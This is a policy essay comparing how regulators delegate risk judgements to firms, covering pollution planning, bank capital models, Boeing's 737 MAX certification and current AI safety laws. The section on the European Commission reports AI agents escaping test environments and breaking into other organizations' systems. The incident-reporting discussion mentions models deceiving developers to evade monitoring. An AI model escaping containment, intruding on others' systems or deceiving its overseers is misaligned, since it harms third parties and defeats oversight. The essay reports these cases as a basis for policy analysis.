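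Bui and Kapon's results give some support to each diagnosis. Technical advice reduced releases of chemicals that stricter rules did not already cover, which suggests that some plants were willing to pollute less but didn't know how. Fees and penalties affected only chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, as one would expect from self-interested firms. Neither finding is decisive, since free advice also saves a self-interested firm money. Bui and Kapon also found that information spread between states through industry networks. If the lessons of required planning spread the same way, Bennear's comparison understates the effect of requiring plans.

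Coglianese and Nash report weaker results for some related programmes. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. An EPA programme for metal finishers seemed successful until a researcher noticed that many of the improvements had come before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

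### Evidence from chemical accidents and food safety

Severe AI incidents probably have more in common with chemical accidents than with routine pollution. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators began developing planning rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that these rules improved safety practices. They also cite a 40% fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But the first rule dates from 1992, so half of that period had passed before any plant had to comply.

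Better evidence is hard to get for rare accidents. Bennear could compare plants because they report their releases every year, but most chemical plants will have no disaster to report, whether they plan well or badly. Regulators turn to planning rules when outcomes are hard to measure, and the same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether the rules work.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that salmonella in meat became less common by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the department introduced HACCP in the late 1990s. Illness from seven bacteria that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer stress that such comparisons don't control for other causes. One may be the department's own testing, since the department combined HACCP with performance standards for salmonella and E. coli.

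Inspectors' findings make it harder to credit the plans for the fall in salmonella. In 2000 and 2001, the department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of the total. It found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. If those plants were typical, salmonella fell while most plants had not finished the analysis on which the approach rests. Incomplete plans may still have helped, because a plant can improve its hygiene without listing every hazard.

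The department could not easily correct the plans. It had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was sound. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all their plants' plans could take up to five more years. The FDA visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the inspections that line was not running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still violated them.

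A regulator of advanced AI would have far fewer plans to read, so it could examine each one before the developer relied on it. It would still need staff who know enough about the risks to notice what a developer has left out. The USDA lacked such staff even for bacteria that scientists had studied for decades.

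## What happened when banks and aircraft makers judged their own risks?

Bank supervisors were in a stronger position than meat inspectors. From 2007, large banks in many countries could calculate their own safety margins, but only with risk models that supervisors had examined and approved. Banks also record what happens to their loans, so researchers can compare a bank's risk estimates with the outcomes. This makes banking the best source of evidence on what firms do when a regulator relies on their estimates.

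A bank's safety margin is its capital, the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors. Banks tend to want less capital than a regulator would choose, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift some of their losses onto others. In the delegation model's terms, the state is how risky a loan is, and a more permissive decision is a lower capital requirement.

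### From flat charges to the banks' own models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, agreed its first capital rules, Basel I, in 1988. The rules sorted assets into broad groups and gave each group a risk weight. Banks needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted amount. Corporate loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe the company was. Critics objected that this gave banks a reason to prefer the riskier borrowers in a group, who paid more interest but didn't require more capital. The rule also made lending to very safe companies more expensive than the risk justified.

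Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within the next year, and the regulator's formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. In the "foundation" version, the bank estimates only this probability, and the regulator supplies the other inputs. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that the bank would lose.

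German supervisors controlled the change closely, according to Behn and colleagues. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the model and delayed approval if they were not satisfied. Once they approved it, every loan in the portfolio it covered moved to the new regime permanently, so the bank couldn't pick out individual loans. Only 45 of 1,603 German banks applied, but they accounted for about half of the lending. Many of these banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to monitor all of them.

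### One borrower, two estimates

Supervisors approved portfolios one at a time, so the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under the flat charge. It reported default probabilities for both, but only those for the first group affected its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan under each regime, and compared the two banks' estimates of the chance that each company would default.

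Between 2008 and 2012, banks reported default probabilities that were 22% to 29% lower when those probabilities affected their capital requirements than when they did not. The median reported probability was 0.38%, which gives a capital charge of €5.19 per €100 of unsecured lending. If that probability was 22% to 29% too low, the correct charge was between €5.85 and €6.09.

The loans under the banks' models defaulted slightly more often than the loans under the flat charge, although the banks had rated them as less likely to default. When Behn and colleagues replaced the banks' reported default probabilities with actual default rates, the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans rose by €34.7 billion, or about 76%.

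The German figures also allow a rough comparison between the models and the rule they replaced. Behn and colleagues divide the model-based loans into four groups with the same number of loans in each, from those the banks rated safest to those they rated riskiest. The table shows the capital charge per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported default probability | Flat charge | Charge based on the banks' estimates | Charge based on actual defaults |
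|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 8.0 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 8.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 8.0 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

If the last column is the right charge, the flat charge is much too low for the riskiest loans, and the banks' own charges are much too low for the loans they rated safest. The average squared error is 10.2 for the banks' charges and 11.3 for the flat charge, so the banks' charges are slightly more accurate if all four groups count equally. But the flat charge is more accurate once the safest-rated group counts about a third more than each of the others, and that group contained the largest volume of unsecured lending. The banks' charges rise in the right order, so their models contained real information about risk, but bias in the models cancelled most or all of that information's value to the regulator. This comparison holds the loans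 fixed, but a flat charge would also have changed which loans the banks made.

### Did the banks know?

Banks understated risk more when they had more to gain. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities, as did banks that depended more on income from lending. The understatement was also greatest for the borrowers rated safest, where a small cut in the reported probability lowers the capital required by the regulator's formula the most. Among the banks using models, however, the larger ones understated the probabilities less, which does not fit the pattern as neatly.

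Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk. They charged an average of 8.8% on loans under their own models and 7.9% on loans under the flat charge, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. The researchers had to infer the rates from company accounts, which was possible for only a small part of the sample. Supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans, so they lacked a checkable fact that might have exposed the problem.

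The understatement came mainly from new loans. The banks' models underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. In 2010 the difference was about one point. When a portfolio moved to the new regime, banks did not lower the default probabilities they had already reported for existing borrowers. A supervisor could easily have noticed such a change.

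Honest mistakes could explain part of this pattern. Suppose several banks estimate the same borrower's risk and each makes some error. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the best terms and is the most likely to make the loan. The estimates that reach the regulator are then too low on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but the higher interest rates suggest it isn't the full explanation, because a bank that won customers by being too optimistic would probably charge them less.

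Giving banks more freedom does not appear to have made their reports more accurate, as it should have if the approval process had made the models too rigid. The advanced version, in which banks estimated more inputs, combined lower risk weights with higher actual losses than the foundation version. This is a comparison of averages, without the controls used in the main tests. It also concerns the total capital charge rather than default probabilities alone, which banks in the foundation version understated more in three of the five years. Banks in the advanced version may have understated the inputs that were harder to check.

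Behn and colleagues do not claim to have found fraud, and they did not work out whether the reform did more harm than good. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and some of that credit may have been useful. The reform also increased the market share of the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage.

### Trading losses and shared loans

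Estimates of trading risk are easier to check than estimates of default, because banks see their trading results every day. Each bank reports its value-at-risk, a loss that it expects to exceed on one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed that loss about 0.63 times per quarter, however much risk it takes. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013, in a main sample of 497 quarterly observations.

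The average was 0.54, close to what accurate models would produce, but it was 0.09 in the calm years from 2002 to 2006 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Falling markets explain part of the rise. To separate their effect from that of incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

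A bank in trouble might also have had a worse model. Begley and colleagues tested this using the way penalties increase with breaches. Regulators set the capital requirement by multiplying the reported risk by three. The multiplier starts to rise at the fifth breach in a year, which also brings closer scrutiny, and reaches four at the tenth. A bank with four breaches therefore has much more to lose from the next one than a bank with five, although their models are probably about equally good. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it.

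These results suggest that a firm's bias changes with its circumstances. Understating risk is most attractive to a bank that is short of capital, because it saves capital immediately and the penalty comes later, if at all. Begley and colleagues found that this effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. A regulator that had estimated the banks' bias from their breaches in 2006 would have thought them exceptionally cautious.

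The penalties may also be too small. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, followed 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and found that those with more breaches were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital. After US regulators changed their rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, banks reported 35% less risk, and underreporting rose by 50%. Sizova expects Basel III, the next version of the international rules, to make matters worse because it halves the extra capital a bank needs after repeated breaches.

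In *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, using data on 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. A given bank also reported lower risk when its own capital was low, so it is less likely that the low-capital banks were simply bolder than the others. The bias was greater for privately held borrowers, about which outsiders know less.

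The direction of this bias is more certain than its size, because estimates of the size have changed. In an early draft of *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) found differences in default probability of up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital, enough to change risk-weighted assets by 33%. Their slides on the same study give a figure of up to 20%.

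The American and German studies also differ on which loans' risks banks understate most. Plosser and Santos found that the bias was greater for riskier borrowers and attribute this to the curve in the regulator's formula. Behn and colleagues use the same curve to explain the opposite pattern. A small cut in the reported probability of default saves more capital on a safe borrower than on a risky one, so a bank has to cut the probability further on a risky borrower to save the same amount. Since the curve can support either prediction, it is weak evidence of motive. The link between understatement and low capital is more convincing because it appears in all three data sets.

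### A floor under the models

Basel III still lets banks use their own models but adds an output floor, which Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* describes as a limit on how far banks can use those models to lower risk weights. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the regulator's standard method would give. If the standard method requires €100 million of capital, the bank needs at least €72.5 million, however safe its models rate the loans. This is capped discretion, because the floor limits how permissive a bank can be when it judges its own risks.

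The floor limits extreme optimism but can leave much ordinary bias uncorrected. If the four groups of German loans were equal in value, the banks' own estimates would require an average of €6.50 per €100. The floor would be 72.5% of the flat €8, or €5.80, so it would not raise the requirement, even though a requirement based on actual defaults would have been €9.40. When the floor does bind, a slightly safer loan no longer reduces the bank's requirement, so the distortion caused by the flat charge returns.

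The European Union introduced the floor at 50% in January 2025 and raised it to 55% in 2026. The EU floor will reach 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use a reduced standard weight of 65% for companies without an external credit rating if the bank's own model estimates their probability of default at 0.5% or less. That concession covers many of the loans for which the German banks were most optimistic. The United Kingdom will introduce the floor at 60% on 1 January 2027, and it will also reach 72.5% in 2030.

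Under existing US rules, the largest banks calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and the standard method, and must meet the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. This is effectively a floor of 100%, because a bank's model can raise the standard requirement but never reduce it. In March 2026, regulators proposed dropping the model-based calculation for credit and operational risk but keeping internal models for trading risk, with no output floor, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. In early December 2026, the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

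The proposal would give banks less discretion over their lending, but it would not make them hold more capital. Schroeder (2026), in *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, reported that capital at the largest banks would fall by 4.8%. The industry had campaigned against an earlier plan that would have raised capital by as much as 20% for some banks. A regulator that takes discretion away from firms still has to decide how strict the rule should be, and firms can try to influence that decision too.

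### How aircraft makers approve their own designs

In aviation, the firm's staff can make safety findings on the regulator's behalf, not just supply estimates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new aircraft design meets its safety requirements. This takes thousands of separate findings, and federal law allows the agency to delegate many of them to private individuals and companies. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturer, who answered to the agency for this work. A 2005 rule created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company ran a unit to make the findings. The company selected the unit's members, and the FAA supervised the unit.

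Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX accidents, it had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. The FAA could keep any finding for itself and usually kept those it considered new or critical. To know which parts of a design were new or critical, it relied heavily on Boeing's descriptions.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight, where it relied on a single sensor. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian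 Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

### What the inquiries found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. The panel also found that the FAA had limited awareness of the software, and saw signs that members of Boeing's unit faced undue pressure. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight, and that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

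The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, looked more closely at motives. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training, and a plan to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Some members of the delegated unit knew of this result but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the unit, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

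Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. The inquiries also found causes other than deceit. Boeing's engineers assumed, as the industry commonly did, that pilots would recognize and correct a fault of this kind within seconds. An honest reviewer can miss an assumption like that because they probably share it.

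A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the system of delegation was appropriate and effective, although it recommended better analysis of how an aircraft's systems interact with one another and with the crew.

The case shows that several safeguards can fail together. The FAA had the legal power to examine MCAS itself, Boeing's representatives had a duty to the agency, and a serious accident was bound to hurt the company, yet a dangerous design was still approved. A regulator planning a similar arrangement can learn from how these safeguards failed.

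A single case can't show how often delegation leads to unsafe approvals, or whether the FAA would have done better alone. Investigators studied the MAX because it crashed, and nobody examined a comparable sample of the very large number of delegated findings that manufacturers' staff had made on aircraft that flew safely. US airlines had no major fatal crash between 2009 and early 2025, when delegation was routine, but pilots, maintenance and air traffic control all contributed to that record. The bank studies could compare the same borrower under two regimes. No such comparison exists for the MAX, because it was only certified with delegation.

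### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assign advisers the members can speak to directly. Companies face penalties if supervisors interfere with the members' work. These rules address the pressure on individual members, though the company still pays them.

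Other provisions require manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a design, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about how people will respond. The 2012 simulator result would be relevant to such a review. The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, the aviation version of the planning rules that apply to food and chemical plants.

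In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. It also heard from members of the unit who still feared retaliation. The formal protections had been in force for some time but had evidently not removed that fear.

### Giving authority back

Delegation also covers finished planes. Each new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and Boeing's unit used to issue these for the company's own planes. The FAA took the task back for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after Boeing found defects in how it had assembled the 787. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts that hold the panel in place. The FAA was issuing MAX certificates when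 Boeing delivered the plane, so taking a task away from the firm does not guarantee that the regulator will catch what the firm missed. After the blowout, the agency limited MAX production to 38 planes a month.

At the end of September 2025, the FAA partly restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates for MAX and 787 planes, and the two began issuing them in alternate weeks. The agency said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the change would free its inspectors to watch planes during assembly.

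Because the FAA and Boeing's unit alternate weeks, the FAA can compare the defects it finds with those the unit reports. If the FAA finds more, it has a reason to take the authority back. The comparison is less reliable if Boeing can choose which planes to present in which week, but assigning planes at random would avoid that problem.

This kind of gradual return works best where results arrive quickly and in large numbers. If 2% of finished planes had a serious defect, an inspector who examined 20 planes a month and found every such defect would expect to find about five a year. An approved design provides much less evidence. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and until then Boeing's record on MCAS looked perfect. The banks' record on trading losses also looked excellent just before the financial crisis. A regulator can therefore use a good record to restore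 a firm's authority over frequent, checkable tasks, but it is a poor reason to delegate decisions whose errors may stay hidden for years.

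## How much do current AI rules leave to the developer?

Governments that began to regulate advanced AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly took the approach the United States had already tried on meat plants and chemical factories. They require the largest developers to write a safety framework, a document describing how the developer will test for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. The companies had the idea first, and the findings at the start of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* state that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that some disclosed too little.

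### What a safety framework contains

A framework usually starts with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. One threshold might be the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The framework then describes the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards the developer will add if it has, such as filters that block dangerous answers. It also sets out who in the company reviews the results and decides whether to release the model.

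In delegation theory's terms, a framework converts test results into a level of permissiveness. Suppose a developer's framework restricts a model to vetted customers (a permissiveness of 0.3) if the model completes more than 40% of the steps in a simulated attack on a computer network, and otherwise allows public release (0.7). The developer has chosen the simulation, the 40% limit and both levels of release. A rival could release the same model to the public by setting the limit at 80% or by using a simulation so hard that few models get far.

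The table shows who makes each choice under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and under the European Union's code of practice, which most large developers have signed.

| Part of the framework | US state laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Developer | Developer, but they must be measurable and cover four named risks |
| Tests | Developer | Developer, but they must be state of the art and usually involve outside evaluators |
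| Safeguards | Developer | Developer, though the European Commission can demand more |
| Who decides on release | Developer | Developer, though the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

The state laws define the harm that a framework has to address. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. California and New York use nearly the same definition. None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable probability for such an event, so a developer that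 accepts a 1% chance per year and one that accepts only a one-in-a-million chance could both comply.

### Having a framework, following it and having a good one

All three states require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks, but none requires the frameworks to be adequate.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes how the governor then negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended law in March 2026. The amended law has no such bar. "Unreasonable" is a vague standard, and a court would have known less about the risk than the developer did, but it could have judged the developer's conduct against something other than the developer's own document.

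Requiring developers to follow their frameworks without requiring those frameworks to be adequate can make the frameworks worse. Coglianese and Lazer warned that firms may plan less if the law enforces only the plans they choose to make. A developer's lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer a promise of "safeguards appropriate to the risk", which is hard to break, over a promise to withhold any model scoring above 40%. Some provisions work against this incentive. New York requires developers to describe their methods "in detail", and all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

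A binding framework can be useful even if the developer wrote all of it. Banks understated their risks more when they were short of capital, and a developer may likewise judge a model more leniently when a competitor has just released a better one. A framework written earlier, under less competitive pressure, would hold the developer to the judgement it made then.

But the developer can rewrite the framework. Under the New York and Illinois laws, it can make a material change without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. So a developer whose new model exceeds a threshold could apparently raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification a few weeks later. Developers have loosened their own commitments before. These limits therefore differ from the caps in delegation models, which the agent cannot move. The developer is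 restrained mostly by the embarrassment of explaining the change.

### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, was the first of these laws. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), their main duties are to draft and implement their own protocols, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the state. The reports to the state include confidential summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

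New York's law copies most of California's requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will receive the confidential reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Repeated violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. The law includes a section on rule-making, so the state may be able to tighten some requirements without passing a new statute.

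Illinois also requires audits, which California and New York do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to assess its internal controls and check whether it has complied with the law's framework requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

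The Illinois General Assembly tried to keep the auditors independent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the usual conflict of interest remains.

The audit also doesn't cover the most important question, which is whether the framework's thresholds are strict enough. If a framework allows the release of a model that can complete 80% of a cyberattack, and the developer follows it, the auditor can report full compliance. The only improvements the auditor must recommend are to how the developer ensures compliance. An experienced auditor might mention a weak threshold anyway, but the developer would have no duty to change it. The law also lets the developer redact the report, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, before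 the state and the public receive it.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that counts as large. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion would lose €50 million if it followed its framework and delayed a release. Even a certain fine of $1 million would not persuade it to delay. The maximum EU fine for the same company is €300 million, so even a one-in-five chance of paying it would outweigh the €50 million. Bad publicity may matter more to the developer than a state fine. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can seek penalties in these states, although California lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

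### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to mitigate distinguishes the EU regime from the state laws, because a developer can fully follow its own framework and still fail to mitigate a risk.

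The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines measurable risk tiers and explains which it considers acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send the AI Office a report on each model.

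The developer therefore still proposes the acceptable level of risk, but it has to justify its proposal to a regulator that can disagree. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

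These are mostly powers to intervene after a release, like the middle course Aghion and Tirole describe, so they come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

The Commission also has few people to use its powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit had about 45 staff for just one manufacturer.

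### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It soon had specific incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. As of October, when Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported these events, the Commission had found no breach of the AI Act and imposed no sanction.

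On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that formal investigations were a possible next step.

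Virkkunen also said that the AI Act requires developers to have outside experts test very capable models. The code contains the detailed requirement and allows exceptions, for instance when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the act starts to apply once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled on the question. If those lawyers are right, the developer has full discretion under EU law over how it contains a model during testing.

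The state laws cover internal use more clearly, because frameworks must address it and developers must send the state regular summaries. But the duty to report incidents is narrow. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident that harms no one might still count if it caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not meet any of these tests.

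### Voluntary federal arrangements

At the federal level, developers have made only voluntary commitments. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, led to a voluntary process in which agencies examine advanced models before release. The requested access period is about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the government had not published the framework for these reviews. Without it, outsiders couldn't tell what the agencies looked for or what would happen if they found a problem.

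On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Like the Illinois law, it relies on an auditor, but it is not legally binding, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face political pressure at most.

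### Where each regime falls between a rule and full discretion

| Regime | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Who chooses the tests? | Who can see the results? | What can follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developer proposes, Commission can object | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; Commission can run its own | AI Office; the public gets summaries at most | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall |
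| California | Developer | Developer | Public gets summaries; state also gets summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million |
| New York (from 2027) | Developer | Developer | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (framework and audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | As in California, plus an auditor with full access | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Auditor and board committee, with no legal right of access | No legal penalty |

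The accord gives developers full discretion, since it rules out no decision and nobody can enforce it. California and New York come very close to doing the same. They require developers to explain how they decide, but any level of permissiveness is lawful if their framework allows it. In the uniform model, full discretion is better than a fixed rule only if the developer's bias is below about 0.29. Disclosure may make the developer behave somewhat better than the model implies, because customers, investors and journalists can react to what it publishes.

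Illinois allows the same range of decisions as California, so it belongs at the same point on the scale. The audits let an outsider check more of the developer's conduct, but they don't limit what the developer may choose. They will make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework quietly, though it can still write a permissive one just as easily.

The EU regime comes closest to capped discretion, because some releases could lead to a restriction or a recall. But the Commission has not announced where the cap is and decides case by case, partly on information from the developer. This recreates the problem of a regulator using a firm's candour against it, and it tempts the developer to test less thoroughly. The duty to run state-of-the-art tests reduces that temptation if the AI Office can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. If the Commission never restricts a model, developers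 may reasonably conclude that they have full discretion.

### Fixed limits already in force

A few fixed rules apply to AI. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a higher percentage than the maximum for failing to mitigate a systemic risk. The AI Act has prohibited some other uses, such as social scoring, since February 2025.

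The image ban has the advantage of a coarse rule, because an inspector can often detect a breach by trying the app. The ban is harder to apply to a general model that produces such images only after a user works around its filters. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also prohibit large developers from operating an advanced model without a current disclosure statement. This rule is also fixed, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. None of these limits determines how freely a developer may release a model that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

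### Could federal law override the states?

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The administration has tried to limit state laws by other means. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) lists three: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None is a statute, and opponents argue that neither the president nor an agency alone can override state law.

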